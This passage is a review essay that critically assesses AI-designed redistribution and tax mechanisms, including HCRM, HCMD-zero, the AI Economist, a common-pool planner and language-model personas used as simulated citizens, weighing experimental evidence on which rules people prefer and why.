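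These answers need some caution because players gave them after choosing which rule they preferred. Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, which splits the fund equally among the four players. An equal split is about as predictable as a rule can be, so some players may have rated the rule they preferred higher on everything.

Koster and colleagues conclude that the system discovered that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that punish free riders. The vote between HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule comes closest to testing this claim, because HCRM is roughly the liberal egalitarian rule with a penalty for free riders added. The penalty seems to have won votes when everyone started with the same amount. When people started with unequal amounts, it made little difference overall and may have lost votes in the most unequal groups. The claim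 therefore seems too general for the data, though HCRM may differ from the liberal egalitarian rule in other ways that also affected the vote.

### Trained people as planners

In Experiment 4, the researchers compared HCRM with human referees. They recruited 61 people who had played an earlier version of the game and trained them to divide the fund so as to win votes, with a reward of £2 for each vote. Each then refereed one of 61 new groups of four (244 players in all), and the same groups also played under HCRM. The endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, one of the harder conditions for HCRM. HCRM won 62.4% of the votes.

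Some players dropped out. Koster and colleagues report in the preprint that 219 players voted, and that HCRM's share of the vote was almost the same, at 62.2%, in the 43 groups that stayed complete.

Players might prefer a faster referee because it lets them earn more per hour, so the researchers delayed HCRM's decisions, using times copied from a pilot group of human referees. HCRM ended up slower than the human referees, at about 40 seconds a round compared with 33, so speed cannot explain why players preferred it.

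The human referees also had an advantage, because unlike HCRM they could take earlier rounds into account. But they responded less to contributions than HCRM did. They were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they paid tail players too little for generous contributions from small endowments.

The training was thorough for an online experiment. Referees completed a tutorial and a 14-question quiz, then played three ten-round practice games with virtual players and learned after each game how many votes they had won. Before the real game, they took the quiz again, scoring 94.6% on average, and played five more practice rounds. The training took between 30 and 60 minutes in total.

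The network had divided the fund in about five million simulated games, and training corrected its weights after each batch, while the people saw only a vote total at the end of each practice game. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that people are a strong baseline because they bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing.

The human referees also had a different task from someone designing a mechanism. They divided the fund round by round, against the clock and probably with some inconsistency, whereas a designer could take weeks to write a rule, calculate its effects and test it. Consistency alone may have won HCRM some votes, since players had only ten rounds to work out what each referee rewarded. The researchers also compared one highly optimised rule with the average of 61 amateurs. Testing HCRM against only the referees who did best in practice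 would have been a harder contest.

Experiment 2 contains a better test of human design than Experiment 4 does. With the same endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, HCRM won only 51.8% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which people had devised without any simulations. Experiment 4 shows that HCRM is more popular than briefly trained people making decisions on the spot, but it is much weaker evidence that people could not design an equally popular rule.

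### How far the results reach

The players were crowdworkers in the UK and the USA, recruited through Prolific Academic and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers collected no personal information, so nobody can check from the data whether votes varied with age, income or political views. They barred people from taking part twice, but without identifiers they could not be certain that every player was a different person. They also excluded games in which someone quit. If people who received almost nothing were more likely to quit, excluding those games would have made HCRM look more popular than it was.

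The stakes were low, at no more than £8 a player, and the vote affected only the last four rounds. Chance decided who got 10 coins and who got 2, and people may feel differently about redistribution when the richer person has worked for the money. Players could not leave a group, save coins from one round to the next or move money out of the referee's reach, as people and companies can under a real tax. A head player who objected could only stop contributing. A rule that relies on withholding payment from low contributors might work much less well if they could leave.

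Players also didn't know that an AI system had designed one of the rules. This helped in comparing the rules, because opinions about AI could not affect the vote. But the vote doesn't show whether people would accept such a rule if they knew an AI system had designed it, and Koster and colleagues note that players might then have preferred a human referee.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also involves political leadership, organised groups that represent different parts of the public, and discussion in which people may change their minds. They worry that the name will mislead people who do not know how the method works, and that it could help lead to government by technical experts.

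This criticism doesn't change the vote counts, but it limits what we can conclude from them. The players chose between two rules that others had selected, and could not propose a third or argue about which was fairer. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later accepted much of this criticism. They describe training on votes as a limited version of democracy that overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also consider research of this kind mostly proof of concept. Nobody has yet tested HCRM outside the game.

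Koster and colleagues have released their data and an analysis notebook, but no independent team appears to have replicated the experiment or reanalysed the data. The closest thing to a replication comes from the same laboratory, where Balaguer and colleagues trained a designer in a similar investment game by having it compete with copies of itself. They report that players consistently preferred its rules to the baselines, which suggests that the first success didn't depend on one network or a carefully chosen opponent. A replication by another team with higher stakes and longer games would be more convincing, particularly in groups with unequal endowments, where HCRM's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule almost disappeared.

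## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Training a rule on simulated people is circular because the simulation has to predict how people will respond to the rule, but the best evidence would come from people who have already played under it. Researchers have tried to get around this by assuming that people try to earn as much as possible, by collecting new data each time the rule changed, and, more recently, by replacing the players with language models.

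### Players who only want money

Koster and colleagues tested the assumption of self-interest in Experiment 3. They trained a second rule, the "rational mechanism", in the same way as HCRM but with simulated players that tried to increase their own earnings instead of imitating people. Each player started with a random level of contribution. After every round, the computer worked out whether giving slightly more or slightly less would raise that player's earnings if everyone else's contributions stayed the same, and moved the contribution in that direction. Unlike real players, the simulated players also knew the exact rule.

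Both sets of simulated players voted by the same formula, so the experiment tested an assumption about how people contribute but not one about how they vote.

Of 736 new people who played under both HCRM and the rational mechanism, 421 (57.2%) preferred HCRM. With unequal endowments, the rational mechanism paid mainly the tail players, who held three of the four votes. But real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail players. The surplus was lower than under HCRM (*p* < 0.001).

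HCRM's lead came mostly from groups with moderate inequality. It won 65.5% of the votes when tail players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 53.4% when they had 2 or 4. The latter is a lead of 20 votes out of 292, which could easily be chance. Koster and colleagues write that the rational mechanism was unsuccessful even in the most unequal groups, though it didn't clearly lose there.

Training on selfish players produced a rule that selfish head players would reject, possibly because the simulated players only ever considered small changes to their contributions. For example, the invented rule from the previous section pays players in proportion to the square of the fraction they contribute. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 and tail players who contribute everything, a head player who contributes 7 coins ends the round with 7.3. Each further coin raises this, up to 8.8 for contributing all 10. A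 simulated player who starts at 7 would increase its contribution to 10 and stay there, while a person might notice that contributing nothing leaves them with 10 coins. A network trained on such simulated players could learn a rule that works only because they don't consider large changes, and that rule would fail with people.

With equal endowments, the two rules nearly tied, with HCRM receiving 71 of 148 votes. In that case, paying people for what they contribute suits both players who care about money and those who care about fairness, and there is no richer player to take from. Koster and colleagues suggest that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts from the same position. However, 148 votes from 37 groups are too few to rule out a moderate preference for either rule.

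Simulated players that sought payoffs were better stand-ins in another experiment from the same laboratory. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule without any human data. Simulated players spent ten steps learning to earn more under a fixed rule. The computer then adjusted the rule according to how the players had done over all ten steps, and repeated this cycle 5,000 times. The researchers tested the final rule on 236 groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10:5:4:3. Average earnings were higher than under an equal split, a random split and two proportional rules, much as the simulation had predicted. The evidence is incomplete, because the researchers had to remove 39% of the responses, which came from a program that had replaced people who dropped out.

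The two experiments had different goals, which may explain the different results. The rule in *The Good Shepherd* was designed to raise total earnings, so it only had to get everyone to contribute. A rule designed to win votes can gain them by taking money from the head player, until that player gives up. Its success therefore depends much more on accurately estimating how much loss a real head player will accept.

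### Collecting new data as the rule changes

HCMD-zero, the follow-up system that Balaguer and colleagues built, deals with the circular problem by repeating the whole process. It begins with a random rule and goes through the following cycle:

1. Groups of four people play two games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers train one network to predict contributions and another to predict votes, using the data from every cycle so far.
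3. Two copies of the rule compete for the votes of these simulated players, and training adjusts the rule to win more of them.
4. The researchers hold simulated elections between all the versions so far. If the newest no longer has a clear advantage, they stop. Otherwise, the new rule goes to a new set of people.

In step 1, people vote between two games that have the same rule and endowments and differ only because people happen to play differently. For example, a player's partners might contribute more in one game, and the player might receive a larger payout. The system needs no outside opponent, because votes from many groups show which patterns of contributions and payouts people like, and it can then look for a rule that produces those patterns more often.

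The researchers also had to decide how much to train the rule before collecting more data from real people. More training in each cycle moves the rule further from what the simulated players' data covers, while less training means more cycles and more paid participants. They chose 2,000 updates for the early cycles and 10,000 for the last one.

The process took seven cycles, 1,656 participants and about $40,000. It used 1,242 games, about a quarter as many as HCRM, and arrived at a similar rule. If tail players had 8 coins and contributed 2 each while the head player contributed nothing, the rule still gave the head player about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle, but 6.1% after the seventh.

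In the final test against the liberal egalitarian rule, HCMD-zero's rule won 54.3% of the votes, almost the same share as HCRM's 54.5%. The result missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (*p* < 0.06, in a test that accounted for votes in the same group being related), and the paper doesn't report how many people voted. Contributions were about the same under both rules, and so was the balance between total earnings and equality.

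The result only weakly replicates HCRM's success with voters, but later summaries make it sound stronger. Tacchetti and colleagues write that the process produced a mechanism more popular than strong baselines that people had devised, but the human test included only one baseline. A more cautious reading is that HCMD-zero found a rule at least roughly as popular as the best simple formula, using much less data and no chosen opponent.

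### How behaviour shifted

The researchers kept every version of the simulated players, so they could check whether older versions predicted later behaviour. They tested each version on the games from every cycle and measured its error with the same kind of penalty used in training, which is higher when a version gives a lower probability to what people actually did.

Older versions of the simulated players did progressively worse on newer games. In predicting fourth-cycle contributions, those trained on only the first two cycles had an error about 23% higher than those whose training included the fourth, and those trained on the first three had an error about 14% higher. Balaguer and colleagues conclude that people had changed how they contributed and voted as the rule changed.

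Some of this gap has other causes. The fourth version had already trained on these games, and its network was larger than the earlier ones. The second and third versions are easier to compare because they were the same size and neither had trained on the fourth cycle. The third did better, but its data was more plentiful as well as newer. The results fit a shift in behaviour, though they don't show exactly how large it was.

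When data is collected repeatedly, people have to live under each unfinished rule, beginning with a random one. This is harmless when they only lose a few coins in a game, but a government could hardly try out a random tax schedule. Balaguer and colleagues say that their method is suitable only where it is safe to expose people to unfinished rules, and suggest restricting the possible rules or doing the early training on simulated data. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will shape the final rule may play strategically to influence it. For example, a head player could refuse to contribute in the early cycles so that the system learns to treat head players generously.

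### Imitating people or inferring their goals

Imitation can work well when the new rule isn't too different from the old ones. In Experiment 2, real players voted on HCRM under 15 combinations of rival rule and endowment. The virtual players' predicted vote shares were off by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and chance variation in the real votes accounts for part of that. The largest error was with equal endowments, where HCRM's predicted share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 12.6 points too low.

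Tacchetti and colleagues compare imitation with inferring what each person wants and then calculating what they would do to get it. If people's goals stay the same, this second approach can in principle predict their behaviour under a rule that nobody has seen. Imitation can only extend patterns in past behaviour, so it can miss a change in which the whole group moves from one stable pattern to another. They give the example of the telephone, which few people had reason to buy until enough others owned one. Contributions to a common fund could collapse in a similar way if people contribute only while most others do. A network trained on cooperative groups would have few examples of such a collapse.

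Inferring goals is difficult because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A player who contributes all 10 coins in every round under the libertarian rule might want as much money as possible, might care about the group, or might simply copy the others. Players with these three motives would behave identically under this rule but very differently under an equal split. To tell the motives apart, researchers need to see choices that people rarely make once they have settled into a routine. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that both approaches can perform poorly outside the situations in their training data.

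Experiment 3 is sometimes relevant to this choice but doesn't settle it, because the rational mechanism's players had an assumed goal rather than one inferred from data. A model that inferred each person's concern for money, fairness and the group might have done much better than those players, and perhaps better than imitation.

### Language models as simulated citizens

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, seem able to simulate people without researchers first running thousands of games. Researchers give the model a description of a person, called a persona, and ask it to answer a survey or play a game as that person would. The personas usually represent a population, unlike AI representatives, which speak for particular participants.

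Supporters hope simulated people will help most with new policies. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that statistical models extrapolate poorly when a policy is new, and that older simulations require researchers to write each person's decision rules by hand. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) compares simulated subjects to a wind tunnel in which designers could test policies before using them.

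Early results were mixed. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reviews two of the best-known studies. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave language models the backgrounds of real survey respondents to see whether the models' answers would follow human patterns. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that such answers could match broad averages but varied too little, changed with the wording of the prompt, and showed different relationships between people's characteristics and opinions than real survey data did.

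Studies of public goods games have since found similar problems. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), simulated players contributed about 35% of their money when contributions were hidden and 60% when everyone could see them. Transparency also makes real people contribute more, but only by about 6%. The simulation matched the direction of the effect but greatly exaggerated its size. A planner trained on these players would rely far too much on transparency.

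*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared language models with people who could choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed, and like people it nearly always ended up in the group with sanctions. But people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free riders. Matching people's average contribution is not enough for a model to stand in for them, because HCRM works partly by penalising low contributions, and players who contribute the same amount for different reasons may respond differently to a penalty.

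### How well they match real citizens

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared simulated South Koreans with respondents to two national surveys. They asked 640 personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The table shows some of the results for their main model, GPT-6-sol. For the middle column, they gave the model no personal details except that it was a Korean citizen.

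| Preferred policy | Detailed personas | "Korean citizen" only | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 90% | 100% | 68% |
| Prepare for floods and heat waves before expanding renewable energy | 97% | 19% | 70% |
| Support families through tax benefits instead of cash | 11% | 0% | 56% |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans instead of reserving more homes for young families | 98% | 50% | 53% |

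Across all eight questions, the detailed personas were off by 31 percentage points on average. Adding a life story didn't help, since personas with only sex, age, education and region were off by 30. The other five models were off by at least 23 points. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that use it.

The simulation was inaccurate for every demographic group, with average errors between 21 and 40 points. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported a policy more than another, the simulation matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. For instance, real Koreans aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than those aged 19 to 29 to favour stronger penalties for environmental harm, but the oldest personas were the least likely of any age group to favour them.

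The personas also showed less disagreement within each group than real people did. When asked for their first and second choices from a longer list, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair 46% to 47% of the time. Two real people with the same characteristics did so only 4% to 8% of the time.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, found even less variety when they matched simulated people with real individuals. They asked language models to simulate the policy choices of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, then placed the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map of preferences based on their choices. The variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of that of the real people's.

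In Chile, the models agreed with the matched person 51% to 57% of the time, while guessing would agree about 50% of the time. On a separate set of Chilean choices, the models were right 53% to 61% of the time, while picking the more popular proposal was right 68% of the time. Telling a model the person's position on the left-right political spectrum reduced its agreement with that person in all six comparisons, perhaps because the model relied on a stereotype.

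The answers also depended on details that should not matter. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. The prompt gave political position as a number on a scale. When it didn't specify which end was left, one model's left-right divisions in Chile were roughly the reverse of the real ones. Labelling the ends largely corrected this, but raised agreement with individual Chileans by only about 4 points.

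The models are also less accurate for some cultures than for others. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) found that most models matched people's emotional reactions to needless paperwork only to a limited extent, and did substantially worse in Eastern cultural contexts.

These errors would be a particular problem for a planner that learns from votes. On the housing question in the table, real Koreans were almost evenly divided, but 98% of the detailed personas chose the same side. A planner trained on these personas would treat the question as nearly unanimous. It would have little to gain from improving the policy for either side and would hardly take account of the people who disagreed.

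### Can they predict how opinions change?

A planner needs to know how people will respond to a change, so Jang and colleagues also tested the models on a real case. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated panellists from real survey records, which included age, sex, province, occupation and party.

Before the panel received any information, 57% of the real panellists who chose a side wanted to resume construction. Among the simulated panellists, the figure ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Giving the models people's party and occupation may have helped a little. Where two groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the more supportive one, but their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

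After the information stage, support rose slightly among the real panellists, to 59.3%, but fell among the simulated panellists in five of the six models. With Qwen-3.8-flash, it dropped from 89% to 61.4%, so the final figure was close to the real one even though support had moved in the wrong direction. The test was not entirely fair, since the simulated panellists read short summaries while the real ones had presentations and study materials.

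Simulated panellists often changed their minds over three rounds of debate, but they ended up with similar views when each wrote alone, without seeing what the others had written. This is a bad sign for simulating a common fund, where what each person does depends heavily on what the others have just done. The experiment didn't test whether language models would influence each other as little when money is at stake.

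A language model may contain better information about a population than its simulated people show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can describe how a population's answers are distributed but can't reproduce that distribution when they answer as one simulated person at a time. Asking for the distribution directly reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The paper warns against using simulated populations in place of survey data for policy.

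*AI Behavioral Science* recommends treating simulated results as hypotheses and testing them on small samples of real people. This would fit well with HCMD-zero's cycle. Language models could replace people in the first few rounds, when the rules are close to random and most are bad. Real players would take over before the differences between the rules became small, because the simulations' errors are far larger than a lead of 4 or 5 points in the vote.

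## Do people prefer the policy that leaves them best off?

Training a planner on votes requires predicting how people will act under a rule and whether they will like it. Researchers can avoid the second prediction by training the planner on a welfare formula instead, such as the players' total earnings. If people reliably preferred the rule that made them best off, both methods would lead to much the same rules, and using the formula would take less work.

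### A tax planner trained on a formula

The best-known planner of this kind is the AI Economist, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. The workers are neural networks that learn by trial and error to maximize their after-tax income minus a cost for effort. A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year all the workers receive an equal share of the revenue. The planner can see what the workers earn but not how skilled they are.

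The planner's reward was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity was the total number of coins, and equality was the Gini coefficient reversed and rescaled to run from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because a worker who faces high taxes before learning to earn anything may stop working. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs first and then random taxes. The planner started optimising tax rates only after the workers had adapted to many different ones.

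The main alternative was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a very simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the AI Economist found almost the same rates. In the full simulation, it beat the formula by more than 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. Saez's formula assumes that workers' responses to tax don't affect each other, but in the simulation a heavily taxed builder bought less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the workers who sold them.

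With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain schedules like this one intuitively. Because the rate dropped above 160 coins, high earners could save tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. The simulated workers learned to do this, but the planner still scored higher than the other tax systems.

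An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reports a test in which Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played five-minute games in groups of four, under no tax, US federal rates, Saez's formula and a schedule the AI had learned. The AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's on productivity times equality, and better than the other three on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. The test was rough, as the researchers removed trading because they found no usable interface for it, and dropped 14 of the 125 games because output was very low. People also blocked each other from reaching resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

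The researchers report productivity, equality and welfare, but no vote on which tax system the players wanted to keep. Since players experienced several systems in random order, a vote would have been easy to add. The exit survey asked players about their strategies and what had confused them.

### What the formula counts

Multiplying productivity by equality in effect gives more weight to coins held by poorer workers. With four workers, the score equals the total number of coins minus one third of the sum of the gaps between every pair of workers. Each coin therefore has a weight of 2 if it belongs to the poorest worker, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and zero for the richest. For example, if the workers have 10, 20, 30 and 60 coins, the total is 120, the six gaps add up to 160, and the score is 66.7. If the richest worker had 90 coins, the score would still be 66.7. The planner therefore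 has no reason to leave coins with the richest worker, except that high taxes may discourage work and so reduce the total.

People can vote for the policy with the lower score. Imagine a tax change that gives the poorest worker 3 more coins and takes 1 from each of the other three. The score rises by 4, but if everyone votes for the option that gives them more coins, the change loses by three votes to one. The reverse change would win by three to one and lower the score by 4. When a formula sets the planner's goal, the people who will pay the tax have no say in which of these results it pursues.

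People also care about things that coins don't measure. Someone might object to a schedule that taxes middle incomes more heavily than high ones, or to rates that change every year for reasons nobody can explain. The simulated workers could respond to a tax only by changing how they worked and traded, and they didn't care how others fared.

### Later tax planners

Later systems have mostly simulated a larger economy or used a different kind of AI to set the taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes TaxAI, a 2024 system that can simulate up to 10,000 households calibrated to US data. In 2025, Mi and colleagues trained a tax planner in the same environment with 1,000 households. They reported that output per person was four times as high as under Saez's formula and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US federal tax schedule. No real tax reform could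 plausibly raise output that much, so these figures probably reflect the simulation's assumptions more than the quality of the taxes.

Rawat calls the original AI Economist result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen formula and on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. Similarly, Tacchetti and colleagues write that results across the whole field are only as good as the model of the economy and its fit to data. They include a follow-up that used the AI Economist to weigh deaths against unemployment in a simulated Covid-19 pandemic.

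Other researchers have used language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) used one as the tax planner and reported the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's, with more equality and little loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses language models for mechanism design, with simulated populations. Researchers still use reinforcement learning as well, for example in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026). Larger simulations and more capable planners may improve predictions of what a tax will do, but they can't establish which results people would choose.

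Rawat describes a climate project that avoids choosing a single formula. In 2025, Biswas and colleagues trained 100 planners, each with a different balance between limiting global temperature and raising economic output. They kept only the policies that no other policy beat on both goals. People could then choose from this set, although the researchers had decided which two goals to measure.

### A pool that can run out

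The best evidence on whether people like a welfare-trained planner comes from a game played by people. In 2025, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues gave groups of four a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner offered every player part of the pool. Players kept some of what they received and returned the rest, which grew by 40% and went back into the pool. The pool could never hold more than 200 units and could not recover once empty. In the first three experiments, games lasted 40 rounds, though players didn't know this in advance. The planner's reward was the total the four players kept, which the researchers call the surplus.

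If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players need to return about 143 to refill the pool and can keep the other 57, or about 14 each, every round. A player who keeps their whole share of 50 gains 36 more that round, but the pool shrinks for everyone. If all four players keep half of what they receive, the pool shrinks by 30% a round and holds fewer than 6 units after ten rounds.

The researchers compared the AI planner with three simple rules. The equal rule gives every player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averages the other two. As in the 2022 study, the researchers trained the planner on virtual players that had learned from 537 human games. In Experiment 1, 40 new groups of people played under each of the four mechanisms.

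| Mechanism | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still active | Gini coefficient of players' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

The AI planner produced a surplus about 150% greater than the proportional rule's, which was the highest of the other three. It also left players less unequal than the proportional rule did (*p* < 0.01). Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because the pool usually ran out and nobody earned much.

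### Excluding players for a few rounds

The proportional rule has a severe flaw because it permanently shuts out any player who returns nothing. That player receives nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return. In one typical simulated game, three players dropped out this way and left the fourth to maintain the pool alone. The equal rule has no penalty, so players can take from the pool until it is gone.

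The AI planner also stopped giving to players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which let them contribute again. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which punish cheating but soon return to cooperation. In that game, two players do best over time if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat.

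The planner also adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. When the researchers gave it false figures for the pool in simulations, it was stricter if the figure was low, but offered more and shared more equally if the figure was high.

The limit on the pool is a likely reason why a planner trained only on total surplus shares equally at all. When the pool is full, players waste anything they return beyond 143 units. For example, if they return 180 of their 200 units, these grow to 252, but the pool can hold only 200, and the players have kept 20 units instead of 57. Strict rewards for contributing help when the pool is low, but when it is full they can push people to return too much. Bringing back players who keep more for themselves then does little harm to the group's total and can even raise it. The researchers note that this moves average contributions close to the best level.

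### A rule that people can write down

The researchers used what they had learned to build a simple rule, which they call the interpolating baseline. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The equal fraction is (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. The rule therefore shares all of a 200-unit pool equally, but 32% of a 190-unit pool, 10% of a 180-unit pool and 0.2% of a 150-unit pool. The researchers chose the power of 22 because it gave the highest surplus with virtual players.

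This one line reproduces the brief exclusions fairly well. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives less than a tenth of a unit when the pool holds 150, about 4 units at 180 and 15 at 190. This excludes them until the other players have nearly refilled the pool, and then they get another chance.

In Experiment 2, with 40 groups for each mechanism, the simple rule and the AI planner both produced more surplus than the proportional rule and did not differ reliably. The simple rule was the most equal. The virtual players had predicted a close result, even though their training data included no games under the simple rule.

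The researchers then trained new virtual players on 990 games and used those players to train a second AI planner. Experiment 3 compared this planner with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. This time the AI planner produced slightly more surplus (*p* < 0.05), while the simple rule produced much less inequality (*p* < 0.001). The reported test statistics suggest that, if we picked one group from each side at random, the AI planner's group would have the larger surplus about 61% of the time and the simple rule's group would be more equal about 76% of the time.

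After the game, players rated how much they agreed with eight statements about the "manager" they had played under. Those under the simple rule rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again. Koster and colleagues write that players "unequivocally preferred" the simple rule. However, each player experienced only one of the two managers, so these ratings are weaker evidence of preference than the votes in the 2022 study, which players cast after trying both rules.

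### Why players may have liked the simple rule

Lower inequality could explain the result even if players cared only about their own money. The planner's reward was the group's total, and a higher total can leave most players with less. In this invented example, the AI planner produces 5% more in total, but three of the four players earn more under the simple rule.

| | Highest earner | Second | Third | Lowest earner | Total |
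|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI planner | 430 | 230 | 200 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Simple rule | 300 | 240 | 220 | 190 | 950 |

In the 2022 study, the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would leave them personally better off, so self-interest is a plausible explanation here too. Players may also have valued equality for its own sake. The researchers have released their data, so others could check whether players with similar earnings still rated the simple rule higher.

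Players may also have liked being able to understand how the simple rule worked. Someone who knows why their offer has dropped can work out how to raise it, while an unexplained drop may seem arbitrary or unfair. People might reasonably value this understanding even if it earns them nothing.

But the experiment gave the simple rule a large advantage. Players under the simple rule read that the manager tended to give to everyone when the pool was large, and favoured those who had returned most when it was small. Players under the AI planner read only that the manager aimed to offer units so that all players would earn as much as possible. The researchers call this message "intentionally less informative". It may even have done harm, because a player who receives nothing for several rounds could feel that the manager has broken its promise.

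By then, the researchers knew that the AI planner shared more equally when the pool was large and excluded people only briefly, and they could have told players this in two sentences. That description would have been incomplete, but so was the one for the simple rule, which omitted how full the pool had to be before equal sharing began. A player who saw 180 of 200 units in the pool might well have expected an equal share, but the rule still divided 90% of the pool according to past contributions. The ratings may therefore show that the simple rule's description was easy to understand, rather than the rule itself.

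The experiment can't separate these explanations because the simple rule was more equal, easier to explain and better described. A better test would present each mechanism with both kinds of description and include an AI planner trained to be as equal as the simple rule. Players would then try two mechanisms and vote, as in the 2022 study.

Experience might also change people's views. In Experiment 4, groups played three games in a row under either the second AI planner or the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, surplus grew under the AI planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under the proportional rule had received fuller instructions. The simple rule's lead in the ratings might therefore have shrunk as players got used to the AI planner, but this experiment did not include the simple rule.

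### The price of simplicity

The tax and pool studies suggest different answers to how much is lost by using a rule that people can explain. Zheng and colleagues saw a trade-off between a tax system's simplicity and the welfare it produces, and their planner beat Saez's well-known formula by a wide margin on the planner's own measure. In the pool game, the simple rule lost only a little surplus. One reason for the difference may be that the researchers designed the simple rule after studying a trained planner, while Saez derived his formula for a different kind of economy. A fairer test would compare the tax planner with a simple schedule that people had written after studying what the planner did.

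In the pool study, the researchers turned a good pattern found by the network into a simple rule that people can explain, criticise and change. The rule still depends on the virtual players, because the researchers used them to choose the power of 22. But anyone can calculate what the rule will pay, which is not true of the trained planner.

The pool study gives designers a reason not to treat total surplus as a measure of what people want. The second AI planner did better on surplus, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have rejected the simple rule, which players liked more. Many players may have earned more under the simple rule, so this result doesn't show that people will choose to be worse off. Ratings are also a flawed target, because if a better description can raise them, a planner trained on ratings could come to favour rules that sound good over rules that work well.

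## What do votes and choices reveal about what people want?

If a better description can raise a rule's ratings, designers have good reason to prefer votes from people who have played under both rules. But a vote records only which of two options someone picked. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. That inference requires assumptions about what the person believed, which options they had and what they were trying to achieve.

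### Four reasons for one vote

A tail player with 4 coins might vote for HCRM over the libertarian rule because she earned more under it. Or she might think that a rule should reward people for the fraction they give, even if she earns less as a result. She might also be reacting to how the two games went. If the head player happened to be generous in the HCRM game, the tail player may credit the rule for her luck. Or she might be guessing. Nobody explained the rules to the players, and someone who always gave most of her coins would never have seen HCRM's penalty for giving less than about half.

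A planner trained only on the votes cannot distinguish these reasons, even though they could lead to different votes in a new game. If she became the head player, she might change a vote cast for higher earnings but would not change one cast for fairness. New partners could change a vote that came from luck, and a clear explanation of the penalty could change one that was a guess.

Recent experience alone can decide a vote. In the HCMD-zero project, people voted between two games that had the same rule, so their votes could only reflect how each game had gone.

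Because the 2022 study balanced the order of the rules, a general habit of favouring the latest game could not have produced HCRM's lead. Players also gained nothing by voting strategically, so they probably voted for the rule they preferred, but their votes don't show why they preferred it.

### What the payouts predict

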